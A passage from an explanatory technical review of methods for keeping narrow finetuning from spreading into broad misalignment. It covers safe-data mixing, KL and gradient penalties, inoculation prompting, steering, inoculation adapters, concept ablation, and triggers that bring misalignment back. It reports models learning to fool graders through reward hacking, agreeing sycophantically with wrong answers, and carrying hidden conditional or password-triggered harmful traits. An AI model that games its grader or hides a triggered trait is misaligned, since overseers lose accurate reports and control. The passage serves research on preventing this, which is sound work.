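In their medical test, simply adding about 300 helpful, honest and harmless examples did not improve behavior on general questions, and even made it slightly worse. They then gave the proxy data A more weight relative to the task data T:

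L = L_CE(T) + λ L_CE(A)

L_CE is the ordinary loss for predicting the given answers. A large enough λ restored good behavior, but the model also learned less of the task. With smaller values of λ, the model overfitted the proxy, reproducing the good answers in the dataset without keeping the good behavior they were meant to represent.

The number of examples cannot explain why Kaczér and colleagues had more success, because their 5% share came to only about 270 examples. Their examples may have been better suited. Azarbal and colleagues used a set of 221 distinct examples, and some of its answers were good only compared with a worse alternative. They found that mixing worked better when they used a more diverse safety dataset instead. The two teams also used different models, judges and cutoffs.

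The topic of the proxy data matters too. In the divisor experiment, where training made a small model agree with users' wrong answers, proxy examples about divisors reduced this sycophancy on divisor questions, but corrections on more distant topics did not.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) reports a similar result. The researchers finetuned a model on 1,000 examples and tested whether the trained behavior carried over to questions about privacy, where it was inappropriate. Adding general alignment data barely helped, even in larger amounts. Adding good answers to 50 questions from the privacy test brought the misalignment rate on the remaining questions down to that of the original model. This is a favorable case because the added questions and the scored questions came from the same set. A developer would first have to find out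 which topics are at risk.

### The colored-points model

Azarbal and colleagues built a toy task to study this pattern without using a judge or having to decide what counts as harm. A small language model receives a point on a plane and a trigger word, and has to name a color. The words come from seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. For the first six, the correct answer is orange or green, depending on where the point lies. For random strings, it is green or blue.

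The experiment has three steps:

1. **Learn the original rule.** The researchers trained the model on 12 words from each category, with 20 points per word. It then answered perfectly, even for new points and new words.
2. **Change one category.** They finetuned it on nine positive-emotion words with a new rule, blue for the upper half of the plane and orange for the lower half. The model learned the new rule, but its accuracy on every other category dropped to zero.
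3. **Add proxy data.** They repeated the finetuning with some correct examples from one other category mixed in.

Adding a single word, such as one food, made the model overfit, so it got that word right but still failed on most other foods and on the other categories. Adding five words from the same category raised accuracy on the rest of that category. For objects, foods, actions and animals, the improvement eventually spread to categories that had no added examples.

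One random string was enough to restore much of the accuracy on other random strings, but accuracy on negative emotions recovered slowly even with five words added, and those words rarely helped any other category. A likely reason is that random strings look nothing like the positive-emotion words that follow the new rule, so the model can separate them easily, whereas "sad" and "happy" are closely related. Learning to separate "sad" from "happy" also gives the model little information about which rule applies to something unrelated, such as a pizza.

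The toy task therefore suggests that the behavior closest to the finetuning topic is the hardest to protect and needs its own examples. It doesn't show how many examples a real assistant would need, because it has only seven categories, each with completely clear old and new rules.

### Misalignment that returns with the context

Safe data can also make a broad trait conditional instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Between 10% and 30% of the recipes were for fish and included a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but became misaligned when a question mentioned fish or the sea.

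*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) explains this as a spurious correlation. In a mix of bad medical advice and generic safe examples, medical situations appear only with harmful answers. The model can therefore learn to be harmful whenever a user mentions a medical situation, whatever the user is asking for.

A small extension of the earlier toy calculation shows the problem. Let k(x) be 1 when the user mentions a medical situation and m(x) be 1 when the user asks for medical advice:

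s(x) = 3a + c·k(x) + b·m(x)

The harmful examples require 3a + b + c = 1, and the generic safe examples require 3a = 0. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at a = 0 and b = c = 1/2. A user who mentions a prescription and then asks how to earn money gets an answer with a harmfulness of 1/2. Adding examples that pair a medical situation with an unrelated request and a good answer imposes a third requirement, 3a + c = 0. Training then ends at c = 0 and b = 1.

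Mai and Kaczér build such examples automatically by taking the opening sentences of random finetuning prompts, up to the first request, and attaching them to copies of ordinary safe examples. In one copy, a worry about security alerts on a laptop comes before a request for the Instagram account of a cartoon character. The good answer stays the same. The copies replace half of the safe data, so training takes no longer. Nobody has to label the data or know its topic.

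They tested this on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with 20% safe data and three runs per condition. The table gives the share of coherent answers that were misaligned when a sentence related to the finetuning topic came before a general question:

| Added safe data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Generic examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Generic examples, half of them duplicates | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
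| Copies with sentences from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Copies with sentences from the finetuning data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Without the added sentence, the model trained with generic examples looked well protected, with rates between 1.9% and 5.6%. The rows for duplicates and everyday sentences show that repeating safe examples does not help, but putting any description of a situation before the request removes most of the effect. Sentences from the finetuning topic remove more. The model's bad advice on the topic itself hardly changed. In the medical test, 98.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 98.8% with generic data.

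Much of the remaining misalignment resembles the narrow behavior. In nine tenths of the leftover medical cases, the model ignored the question and gave bad advice about a health problem the user had mentioned in passing. The study tests one model and one proportion of safe data, and its test sentences come from the same topics as the copied ones. The method would not cover a trigger that never appears in the finetuning prompts, such as an unusual output format.

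### What each penalty holds fixed

Mixed-in data rewards particular answers. Penalties instead compare the model with its earlier self, or restrict the direction in which training may move it.

The KL penalty compares output probabilities. For two distributions p and q over possible next tokens, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

It is zero only when the two are identical. With p_θ for the model in training and p₀ for the original, the loss becomes

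L = L_CE(T) + λ D_KL(p_θ‖p₀)

This formula doesn't specify which prompts to compare the models on. Kaczér and colleagues use the finetuning data, while Azarbal and colleagues use the proxy data.

Feature-distance penalties compare the activations inside the network instead of its outputs. Kaczér and colleagues tested one named LDIFS, for the squared (ℓ₂) distance in feature space:

L = L_CE(T) + λ ‖x_θ − x₀‖²

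Here x_θ and x₀ are the activations of the current and original models at every fifth layer, each concatenated into one vector. Azarbal and colleagues applied a similar penalty to every layer, computed on the proxy data.

Gradient projection adds nothing to the loss. It computes the gradient g_T on the task data and g_A on the proxy data, and removes from g_T the part that lies along g_A:

g = g_T − (g_T · g_A / ‖g_A‖²) g_A

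If g_T = (3, 1) and g_A = (1, 1), the result is (1, −1), which is at right angles to g_A. A small step along it changes the task loss but, to a first approximation, not the average proxy loss.

| Method | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | Output probabilities on the chosen prompts |
| Feature distance | Internal activations on the chosen prompts |
| Gradient projection | Average loss on the proxy data, for small steps |

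Holding the average loss fixed is a weak constraint, since the model can get worse on some proxy examples if it gets better on others. The guarantee also weakens in practice, because common optimizers rescale the projected gradient weight by weight. Holding the activations fixed is much stricter, because it penalizes any internal change on the chosen prompts, even one that doesn't alter the answer.

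In Azarbal and colleagues' medical test, mixing the 300 proxy examples into the training data did not help, but a KL penalty on the same examples gave one of the two best trade-offs between general good behavior and learning the task. The other came from direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, measured against the original model. Safe LoRA and O-LoRA, which restrict the weight update itself, did poorly.

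The difference between mixing and the KL penalty follows from what each rewards. Mixing rewards one written answer per question, and somebody else wrote it. The KL penalty uses all the probabilities that the original model gives to possible next words, which carry far more information about how that model behaves. If the original model had written the answers, the two methods would be closely related, because the average loss on its own answers is

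H(p₀) + D_KL(p₀‖p_θ)

where H(p₀), the entropy of the original model's answers, does not depend on the weights being trained. Mixing in enough such answers amounts to a KL penalty with the two distributions in the opposite order. This may be why self-written answers did less damage to coherence in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments.

### The medical case in numbers

Kaczér and colleagues' medical experiment with the 7-billion-weight model allows a direct comparison between penalties and added data. The suppression formula from Riché and colleagues gives, for the KL penalty,

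(19.75 − 1.58) / (19.75 − 0.08) = 0.92

where 0.08 is the original model's rate. The retained share is the same kind of ratio for bad medical advice, which the original model gave in 0.23% of answers:

(35.77 − 0.23) / (51.73 − 0.23) = 0.69

| Training | General misalignment | Suppressed | Medical misalignment | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 19.75% | 0% | 51.73% | 100% |
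| KL penalty | 1.58% | 92% | 35.77% | 69% |
| LDIFS | 20.21% | −2% | 51.27% | 99% |
| 5% random safe data | 4.42% | 78% | 52.00% | 101% |
| 5% selected safe data | 1.48% | 93% | 52.35% | 101% |

The KL penalty and the selected data reduce unwanted generalization by nearly the same amount, but the penalty also removes almost a third of the narrow behavior. The real loss is probably larger, because the penalty also cut the share of incoherent medical answers, which never count as misaligned, from 32.07% to 3.54%. Among coherent answers, the penalty lowered the misaligned share from about 76% to about 37%, so the model kept only half of the narrow behavior. With the selected data, the share stayed at about 77%.

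The penalty's strength can be tuned:

| λ | General misalignment | Medical misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 0.79% |

At 0.03, the penalty removes about half the spread and leaves the measured rate of bad medical advice unchanged. By 0.3, the model learns almost nothing. No setting in between matches the selected data on both measures.

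Medicine was also the most favorable of the four datasets for the KL penalty. By the same calculation, the penalty retained 47% of the narrow behavior for insecure code, 38% for legal advice and 31% for security advice, while the selected data retained at least 95% each time.

The choice is less clear in the 32-billion-weight model. After medical finetuning, the KL penalty reduced general misalignment from 35.42% to 2.50%, while 5% selected data left 7.89%. The penalty again reduced the narrow behavior more, from 64.33% to 37.67%, compared with 59.20% for the selected data. Raising the selected data to 20% reduced general misalignment to 1.17% and left the narrow rate at 58.80%. A developer who can obtain the extra examples therefore does better with data at both model sizes, at least on the standard questions. Mai and Kaczér did not test penalties with added context, so these experiments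 don't show whether a KL penalty leaves less conditional misalignment.

LDIFS had almost no effect. In the medical test, general misalignment stayed between 20% and 22% as λ rose from 0.01 to 1.0, and the narrow behavior didn't change either. The penalty was probably too weak throughout this range to affect training, so the result is weak evidence against feature-distance penalties in general. Azarbal and colleagues got promising results with their version in the divisor experiment. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses a more selective variant that constrains only the sparse-autoencoder features that cause misalignment.

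### Why the KL penalty did best in one study and worst in another

Azarbal and colleagues found that the KL penalty was among the best methods for the medical task. But Riché and colleagues found that it was the worst of their four baselines on average across nine setups, even though they picked the best of three penalty strengths for each setup.

One possible explanation is that the teams computed the penalty on different kinds of data. A penalty on the finetuning data directly restricts how the model learns the task, while a penalty on outside data does not. In the toy calculation, a penalty on medical answers shrinks all of 3a + b, while a penalty on other questions shrinks only 3a.

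This distinction separates Kaczér and colleagues from the other two teams and may explain why their KL penalty reduced narrow learning so much. But it cannot explain the conflict between Azarbal's and Riché's results, because both teams computed the penalty on data from outside the task. Riché and colleagues deliberately followed the earlier method. They used 1,000 examples (9,500 in the cipher setup) from No Robots, a general collection of instructions and answers that shows neither the wanted nor the unwanted trait.

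A better explanation is that the tests differed in which traits had to spread. In Azarbal and colleagues' medical test, the ideal model gave bad advice on medicine and behaved like the original everywhere else, which is what a KL penalty on non-medical prompts encourages. In Riché and colleagues' setups, the model also had to apply a new habit, such as answering in French, to every topic. The original model answers the No Robots prompts in English, so French answers to them raise the penalty just as harmful ones do.

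The toy calculation gives the same result if French, like harm, has one weight for sports questions and another for all questions. A strong penalty on outside prompts pushes the all-questions weights for both traits to zero, so neither trait spreads. Riché and colleagues designed their setups to reveal this outcome.

The divisor experiment complicates this account. The arithmetic skill had to extend to new kinds of problems, and Azarbal and colleagues still found the KL penalty promising, although gradient projection gave the best combination of skill and honesty. The results were very uncertain even with six runs per method, but the penalty clearly did not block the skill as it seems to block French.

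This is probably because the penalty data in that experiment were corrections about capital cities. Getting better at finding divisors shouldn't change a model's answers about capital cities, so it adds nothing to the penalty, but sycophancy changes those answers directly. Three of the wanted traits in Riché and colleagues' setups (French, capital letters and advertising) change the answer to almost any prompt.

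A KL penalty therefore seems to conflict with a wanted trait when the trait should change the model's answers to the penalty prompts, not merely because the trait has to generalize. This suggests choosing penalty prompts that would elicit the unwanted trait but not the wanted one. Such prompts may not exist for a habit like answering in French. A developer could instead compare the finetuned model with the original model instructed to answer in French, so that the reference already shows the habit.

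Varying only the penalty prompts while keeping the model, data and judge the same would settle the question, but neither team did this. The studies also differ in other ways that could matter. Azarbal and colleagues' proxy examples for the medical test showed helpful and harmless behavior, whereas No Robots is neutral. Riché and colleagues also trained larger models in several setups.

### Penalizing steep gradients in reinforcement learning

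In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty is also commonly used to limit reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its grader to earn a high score without doing what the developer wanted. The grader is usually more accurate on answers like those of the original model. Keeping the trained model close to the original therefore makes the grader's scores more trustworthy, but it also limits how much the trained model can learn.

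Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the penalty on distance with one on steepness. If J is the average score that the model earns from the grader, training maximizes

J − γ ‖∇J‖²

where ∇J is the slope of the score in the weights. This favors flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely alter the score. The researchers argue that hacked solutions are often steep. If an odd bracket turns a wrong answer into a top score, then two answers with nearly the same meaning get very different scores, and at least one of those scores must be wrong. To estimate the extra term cheaply, they compute the gradient twice, the second time after a small step along the first, and take the difference.

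They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on school math, with another language model as the grader. Before training, it solved 37.5% of the test problems. Training without a penalty taught it to fool the grader, and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. In a smaller model with a rule-based grader, where there was less to exploit, the KL penalty lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, while the gradient penalty raised it to 56.2%.

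These experiments measured performance on the trained task and did not test whether a harmful trait spread to other topics. The mathematical argument also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens. It covers only errors that create steep peaks in the score. If a grader consistently rewards the same mistake, the peak is flat, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could then make reward hacking more likely.

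## Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Added data and penalties discourage a model from learning a broad harmful trait. A developer can instead make learning the trait unnecessary by having something other than the trained weights produce it during training. This source can be an instruction, a vector added to the model's activations, or an adapter, which is a small set of added weights that a developer can train, switch off or remove on its own. The developer removes the source after training. Researchers call this method inoculation.

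### Why the kept weights learn less

Gradient descent changes weights only where doing so lowers the loss. If an instruction already makes the model give harmful medical answers, the harmful part of each training example adds little to the loss, so training does little to shift the weights toward harmful answers.

In the toy calculation, let h be the harmfulness that the outside source supplies during training:

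s(x) = h + 3a + b·m(x)

The medical data still require a total of 1. With h = 0.8, the weights have to supply only 0.2, and gradient descent from zero ends at a = 0.06 and b = 0.02. After the developer removes the source, answers have a harmfulness of 0.2 on medical questions and 0.18 on others, compared with 1 and 0.9 after ordinary training. If the medical answers are also in French, nothing outside the weights supplies the French, so the model learns it in full and the habit spreads to other topics as it does in ordinary training.

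If the source supplies too much of the trait, the trained weights work against it to offset the excess. With h = 1.5, for example, training ends at a = −0.15 and b = −0.05.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give a similar formula for real models and any trait T:

T_after − T_before = k (T* − T_prompted)

T_before and T_after are the trait's levels without the instruction, before and after training. T_prompted is its level with the instruction before training, and T* is its level in the training data. The factor k is the share of the learned change that remains when the instruction is removed. Suppose T* is 80 and k is 0.9. If the instruction already brings the model to 70, training raises the trait without the instruction by 9 points, compared with 63 points if the instruction brings it only to 10.

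The formula also shows that inoculation can separate two traits only if the source supplies one without the other. Wichers and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief. When they added a request for brevity to the training prompts, the model still learned almost all the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. They then trained on answers that were empathetic and playful, and requested playfulness. This blocked both traits, probably because playful answers also tend to be empathetic.

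### Inoculation prompting

In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a short instruction to the training examples, finetuned as usual, and left the instruction out afterward. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on math problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary finetuning, the model showed both habits in unrelated conversations. When the training examples included an instruction to always speak Spanish, the finetuned model answered unrelated questions in English and still often used capitals. When they included an instruction to capitalize instead, the model kept the Spanish but not the capitals. The separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, where the Spanish instruction also weakened the learning of capitals, but this did not happen in a smaller Qwen model.

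To prevent emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues told models during training that they were malicious, evil assistants. This greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still showed the narrow behavior in each dataset, such as writing insecure code.

The instruction's meaning matters. A placebo with similar wording that did not mention flawed code failed to prevent misalignment. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a Qwen model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model during later training that it was Bob worked about as well as telling it to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with Alice, a character who writes in capitals.

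Wichers and colleagues tested whether a model can still learn a skill from flawed examples. They finetuned Qwen 2 7B only on programming solutions that passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value. The training prompts asked for code that would work on that test and fail on other inputs. With two of the four such prompts tested, the finetuned model wrote correct solutions more often than the original model. It probably learned code syntax and how to follow instructions from the examples.

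A developer can partly predict which instruction will work by testing how much of the unwanted behavior each one brings out before training. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that brought out more of the behavior also prevented it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was Qwen 2, which had no chat training. None of the instructions made it hack beforehand, but they still reduced hacking afterward, which the test would not have predicted.

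Small changes in wording can also matter. In a version of the divisor experiment, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct reduced sycophancy much more than telling it to "respond" that way. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that on a rebuilt version of this test, inoculation rarely led models to correct users' false claims. Fixing sycophancy requires the model to give the right answer as well as suppressing its agreement.

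The largest application so far comes from Anthropic. In a 2025 study cited by Riché and colleagues, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning. They presented reward hacking as acceptable in the instruction, and broad misalignment fell even when the model still learned to hack.

In reinforcement learning, an instruction that permits hacking can also make the model try more hacks in the answers it writes for training. One remedy, recontextualization, is to generate the answers under an instruction that discourages hacking and then train on them under one that encourages it.

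### Preventative steering

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in 2025. It supplies the trait through the model's activations instead of its prompt:

1. The developer asks the model the same questions under two system prompts, one calling for the trait and one calling for its opposite, and keeps the answers that show the intended behavior.
2. At a chosen layer, the developer averages the activations over each set of answers and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a vector v that points toward the trait.
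3. During finetuning, the developer adds a multiple of this vector to the layer's activations at every token, so that h becomes h + εv.
4. After finetuning, the developer stops adding the vector.

Kaczér and colleagues' experiments compare steering and prompting on the same data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model:

| Dataset | General questions: ordinary | With prompt | With steering | Trained topic: ordinary | With prompt | With steering |
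|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 1.92% | 0.08% | 51.60% | 53.17% | 51.28% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 16.46% | 1.00% | 22.73% | 18.07% | 3.93% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 9.75% | 0.17% | 51.73% | 52.47% | 29.67% |
| Security | 26.25% | 17.88% | 1.75% | 16.83% | 14.67% | 6.17% |

Steering removed at least 93% of the general misalignment that finetuning had added, while the prompt removed 32% to 53%. But steering also greatly reduced the narrow behavior on every dataset except code. Kaczér and colleagues found the prompt more effective in the 32-billion-weight model. In reinforcement learning on math, steering stopped the model from improving.

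The prompt may be weak in the smaller model because of that model's safety training. Riché and colleagues found that the standard "malicious, evil" instruction often failed to bring out emergent misalignment in their models, possibly because the models refused. By the formula above, an instruction that fails to bring out a trait can't inoculate well against it.

### What steering does to the gradient

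*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether inoculation prompts and steering vectors both work by lowering the loss. The experiment used Qwen2.5 7B and a dataset of openly evil answers, on which the untrained model had an average loss of 3.70. Inoculation prompts lowered the loss to 3.36, as the explanation predicts. The steering vector, at the paper's main strength of ε = 2, raised it to 3.97, about as much as a random vector of the same size.

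Steering still worked, and worked better at higher strengths. Ordinary finetuning produced a model with an evil score of about 92 out of 100. The score fell to 63.3 at ε = 1, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9, although the loss was lowest at ε = 0.75.

The explanation is the case of h above 1 in the toy calculation. Because the method adds the same vector at every token t, the chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σ ⟨∇L at token t, v⟩

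Up to ε = 0.75, adding more of the vector lowers the loss, so training still pushes the activations toward the trait. Beyond that point, the vector supplies more of the trait than best fits the data, and training pushes the activations away from it. Grant and colleagues measured this push as the cosine between the direction of gradient descent and the trait vector. The cosine was 0.012 in ordinary training, 0.002 with inoculation prompts and −0.021 with steering at ε = 2.

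This reversal lets steering reduce a trait that a model already has. When the researchers kept training an already evil model on evil answers, steering left its score 61.0 points lower than training without a defense did. Their inoculation prompts made a difference of only 0.7 points.

But the push along this one direction doesn't fully explain either method. When Grant and colleagues removed that part of the gradient, without steering or prompts, the model became about as evil as it did with the full gradient (89.6 compared with 90.0). Removing it during inoculation prompting did not weaken the protection. The model can evidently learn the trait through other directions, and the prompts must block some of those too.

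Both methods also suppressed a harmless habit, writing in capitals. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capitals and chose strengths at which the model still learned about half of the capitalization. At those strengths, prompting reduced the evil score from 91.9 to 31.5, and steering to 37.5. Stronger versions removed nearly all the evil behavior but also prevented the model from learning to write in capitals.

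### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues supply the trait with a trained adapter. In the setup with dangerous sports advice in French, the method has three steps:

1. **Train an inoculation adapter.** They took 5,000 ordinary user prompts, had another model rewrite the answers to be extremely harmful, and trained an adapter on them. This data contained neither French nor the sports questions.
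2. **Train a task adapter.** They froze the inoculation adapter and left it attached while training a new adapter on the French sports advice.
3. **Discard the inoculation adapter.** The finished model keeps only the task adapter.

Suppression depends on which trait the adapter carries. A random adapter of the same size gave about the same results as ordinary finetuning, and an adapter trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait much less than one trained on the unwanted trait itself. Adapters trained on the same questions as the task data worked no better than those trained on other questions.

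An inoculation adapter that is always fully on can also interfere with learning the wanted trait. Two variants therefore add gates, which adjust the adapter's strength for each token. An adapter multiplies a token's activation x by two small matrices, A and then B. In the gated version, its contribution becomes

B(g(x) ⊙ Ax), with g(x) = σ(Wx + b)

where σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gates start half open and learn 30 times as fast as the task adapter, so that they settle first.

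The complementary-gated version also scales the task adapter, in the opposite direction:

B_inoc(g(x) ⊙ A_inoc x) + B_task((1 − g(x)) ⊙ A_task x)

If a gate is at 0.9, the corresponding part of the inoculation adapter runs at 90% strength and the matching part of the task adapter runs at 10%. The task adapter contributes little to the output where the inoculation adapter is active, so it also gets a weaker training signal there. The developer also discards the gates after training.

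### Removing the concept instead

Concept ablation finetuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the reverse of inoculation. It removes the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training. The developer first finds directions that represent the concept, by comparing activations before and after finetuning and having a person or another model interpret the main differences. If the columns of Q are these directions, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to one another, each activation h becomes

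h − QQᵀh

This removes the part of h that lies along the concept's directions. The removal affects both the model's output and the gradient, so training can't use those directions. The developer stops removing them once training is over.

In the toy calculation, inoculation leaves less for the weights to learn, so both a and b stay small. Ablation blocks a but leaves the full loss in place, so training ends at the narrow solution, b = 1. Ablation is therefore useful if the developer wants to keep the narrow behavior. But if the chosen directions miss part of the concept, the remaining loss can push the model to learn the concept through the missed part.

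### Nine setups

Riché and colleagues compared all these methods, along with a KL penalty, on their nine pairs of wanted and unwanted traits. To average over the setups, they scaled each trait so that the original model scores 0. A score of 1 matches the clean-data model for the wanted trait and the ordinarily finetuned model for the unwanted trait.

| Method | Wanted trait kept | Unwanted trait suppressed |
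|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | Less than with prompting or steering | Strongly |
| Gated adapter | About as much as with steering | More than with steering |
| Complementary-gated adapter | About as much as with ordinary finetuning | About as much as with steering |

On average, the three adapter versions form the Pareto frontier, with prompting, steering, concept ablation and the KL penalty behind it. But results varied greatly between setups, and the confidence intervals on the averages are wide, so the experiments don't establish how much better adapters are than prompting or steering, or whether the order would hold for other traits.

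Riché and colleagues selected variants in a way that favored the older methods. In the four setups with emergent misalignment, they reported the best of three versions of prompting and of steering, but only the first inoculation adapter they tried. The concept ablation result is harder to interpret because they took the directions from the inoculation adapter, whereas the original method takes them from a model finetuned on the task.

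### A skill that no prompt can bring out

The French-cipher setup shows the clearest advantage of adapters over prompts. The cipher shifts each letter forward in the alphabet by an amount that depends on its position i in the word, counting from zero:

shift = (7 + i) mod 21

The cipher turns the French word "chat" into "jpjd" by moving its letters forward 7, 8, 9 and 10 places, wrapping around after z. Llama 3.1 70B can't reliably do this when told the rule, so an inoculation prompt that describes the cipher supplies almost none of the unwanted skill. In Wichers and colleagues' formula, T_prompted is close to zero, and the model has to learn the whole skill from the data.

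Riché and colleagues first trained an adapter on about 48,000 encoded answers so that it learned the cipher, then attached it while training a task adapter on 50,000 answers in encoded French. Because the first adapter already handled the encoding, the task adapter mainly had to learn to answer in French. All three adapter versions learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher.

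The cipher was hard to learn even without protection. After ordinary finetuning on 5,000 examples, the decoded French scored close to 0 for quality, and after 50,000 it scored a little over 0.20. The test therefore shows that adapters can block the early stages of learning a new skill, but it doesn't establish whether they can block a skill the model would otherwise master.

Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it on request, whereas prompting did not. In a model without chat training, only adapters reduced sycophancy, and only partly.

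### Triggers that bring the trait back

The main objection to inoculation prompting is that the model may still learn the trait but show it only under certain prompts. In *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) examine seven setups and argue that some of the apparent suppression comes merely from changing the prompt between training and testing.

The toy calculation shows how this could happen. Let p(x) be 1 when the prompt resembles the training instruction and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the medical weight for simplicity,

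s(x) = h + 3a + 3c·p(x)

The instruction is present in every training example, so the data require only that 3a + 3c = 1 − h. If the instruction has no effect on the untrained model, then h = 0 and gradient descent ends at a = c = 1/6. Removing the instruction then halves the harmfulness, from 1 to 1/2, even though the instruction supplied none of it. Removing it would also weaken French, which is split the same way, and a prompt that resembles the instruction would bring both traits back in full.

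Control experiments suggest that this effect is real but does not explain most of the suppression. In Grant and colleagues' tests, models trained with random or neutral prompts kept 95–97% of the evil behavior, so changing the prompt alone did little. But a single fixed prompt protected much better than prompts drawn from a set of three, with sycophancy scores of 5.6 for single prompts, 41.1 for the set, and 94.1 without protection. A fixed prompt is probably an easier cue for the model to depend on. Most of the remaining evil behavior also disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from the one in training.

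*Conditional misalignment* tested inoculation on insecure code, a dictator's persona and obvious lies. In all three cases, inoculation prevented misalignment on ordinary questions. But misalignment returned when the models received the training instruction or harmless instructions with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. A user could therefore trigger it by accident.

The problem shrank but did not disappear when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning. Both conditions are likely in Anthropic's production training, so triggers may be less common there. But the 75–90% reduction doesn't show that the remaining misalignment has no triggers.

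Adapters may avoid this problem because a user's prompt can't reattach an adapter that the developer has discarded. Riché and colleagues tried their four kinds of trigger prompt, such as negations of the training instruction, in three setups. After inoculation prompting, all four brought out the unwanted trait. They found no new triggers with the plain adapter, some weak ones with the gated adapter and clear ones with the complementary-gated adapter, though these were still much weaker than those from inoculation prompting. The gated versions may have triggers because a gate can close in some contexts, leaving the task adapter to learn the trait there.

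To separate a new trigger from the ordinary effect of a prompt, they define its strength as

[u_trained(P) − u_trained(N)] − [u_original(P) − u_original(N)]

where u is the rate of the unwanted trait, P is the tested prompt and N is a neutral one. If P raises the rate from 2% to 22% in the trained model and from 0% to 5% in the original, the strength is 15 percentage points.

Handwritten tests can miss unexpected triggers, so Riché and colleagues also used an automated auditor, a language model that searches for harmful behavior in conversation. They collected the most effective prompts it found against any model and tried them on every model. These prompts did not make the models trained with plain or gated adapters significantly more misaligned than the original model. This evidence is weak because the search covered only two setups and 20 conversations per model. Direct requests could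 still bring out the unwanted trait in models trained with adapters.

### Stratified inoculation

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, September 2026) introduced stratified inoculation, a newer method that reduces accidental triggers without an adapter. It uses a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These examples get varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, including neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negations of the inoculation instruction. All other examples get the inoculation instruction.

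This contrast shows the model which prompts should not bring out the trait. In the toy calculation, clean examples with neutral prompts require 3a = 0, and clean examples whose prompts resemble the instruction penalize responding to that resemblance. The method combines inoculation with varied contexts like those Mai and Kaczér used in their safe data.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested six pairs of traits with three runs each. Clean examples made up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them to fill 25% of the training positions. In all six setups, the unwanted trait appeared less often than with ordinary inoculation when prompts did not ask for it, including under kinds of prompts that training had not covered. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average, and emergent misalignment was lower in all three setups with harmful advice.

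Repeating the clean examples explains part of this gain. Ordinary inoculation improved when it used the same repeated examples, but stratified inoculation still did better on both traits. It also worked when clean examples made up only 1% of the data.

Misclassifying mixed examples as clean made the unwanted trait appear substantially more often, while misclassifying clean examples as mixed had little effect. Developers should therefore leave doubtful examples in the inoculated group. The errors in this experiment were random, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss subtle cases.

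The trait still appeared more often across the tested prompts than in models trained entirely on clean data, and explicit requests could still bring it out. Replacing up to half of the mixed answers under the inoculation instruction with clean ones weakened the response to that instruction roughly in proportion. In another version, the researchers made the trait depend on a password, which a company could strip from users' messages. Wrong or altered passwords brought out the trait much less than the right one, but the researchers did not search systematically for other prompts that might bypass the password.

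## Restricting the update with LoRA, fewer layers or fewer steps

Inoculation reduces how much of an unwanted trait the model has to learn. Developers can also restrict the weight update directly by training only a few weights, allowing changes only in certain directions, or training for only a short time. Many already do some of this to save computing power. But changing only a few weights can still affect the model's behavior in many situations.

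### How LoRA works

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to them. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, gives the formula for a weight matrix W₀ as

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

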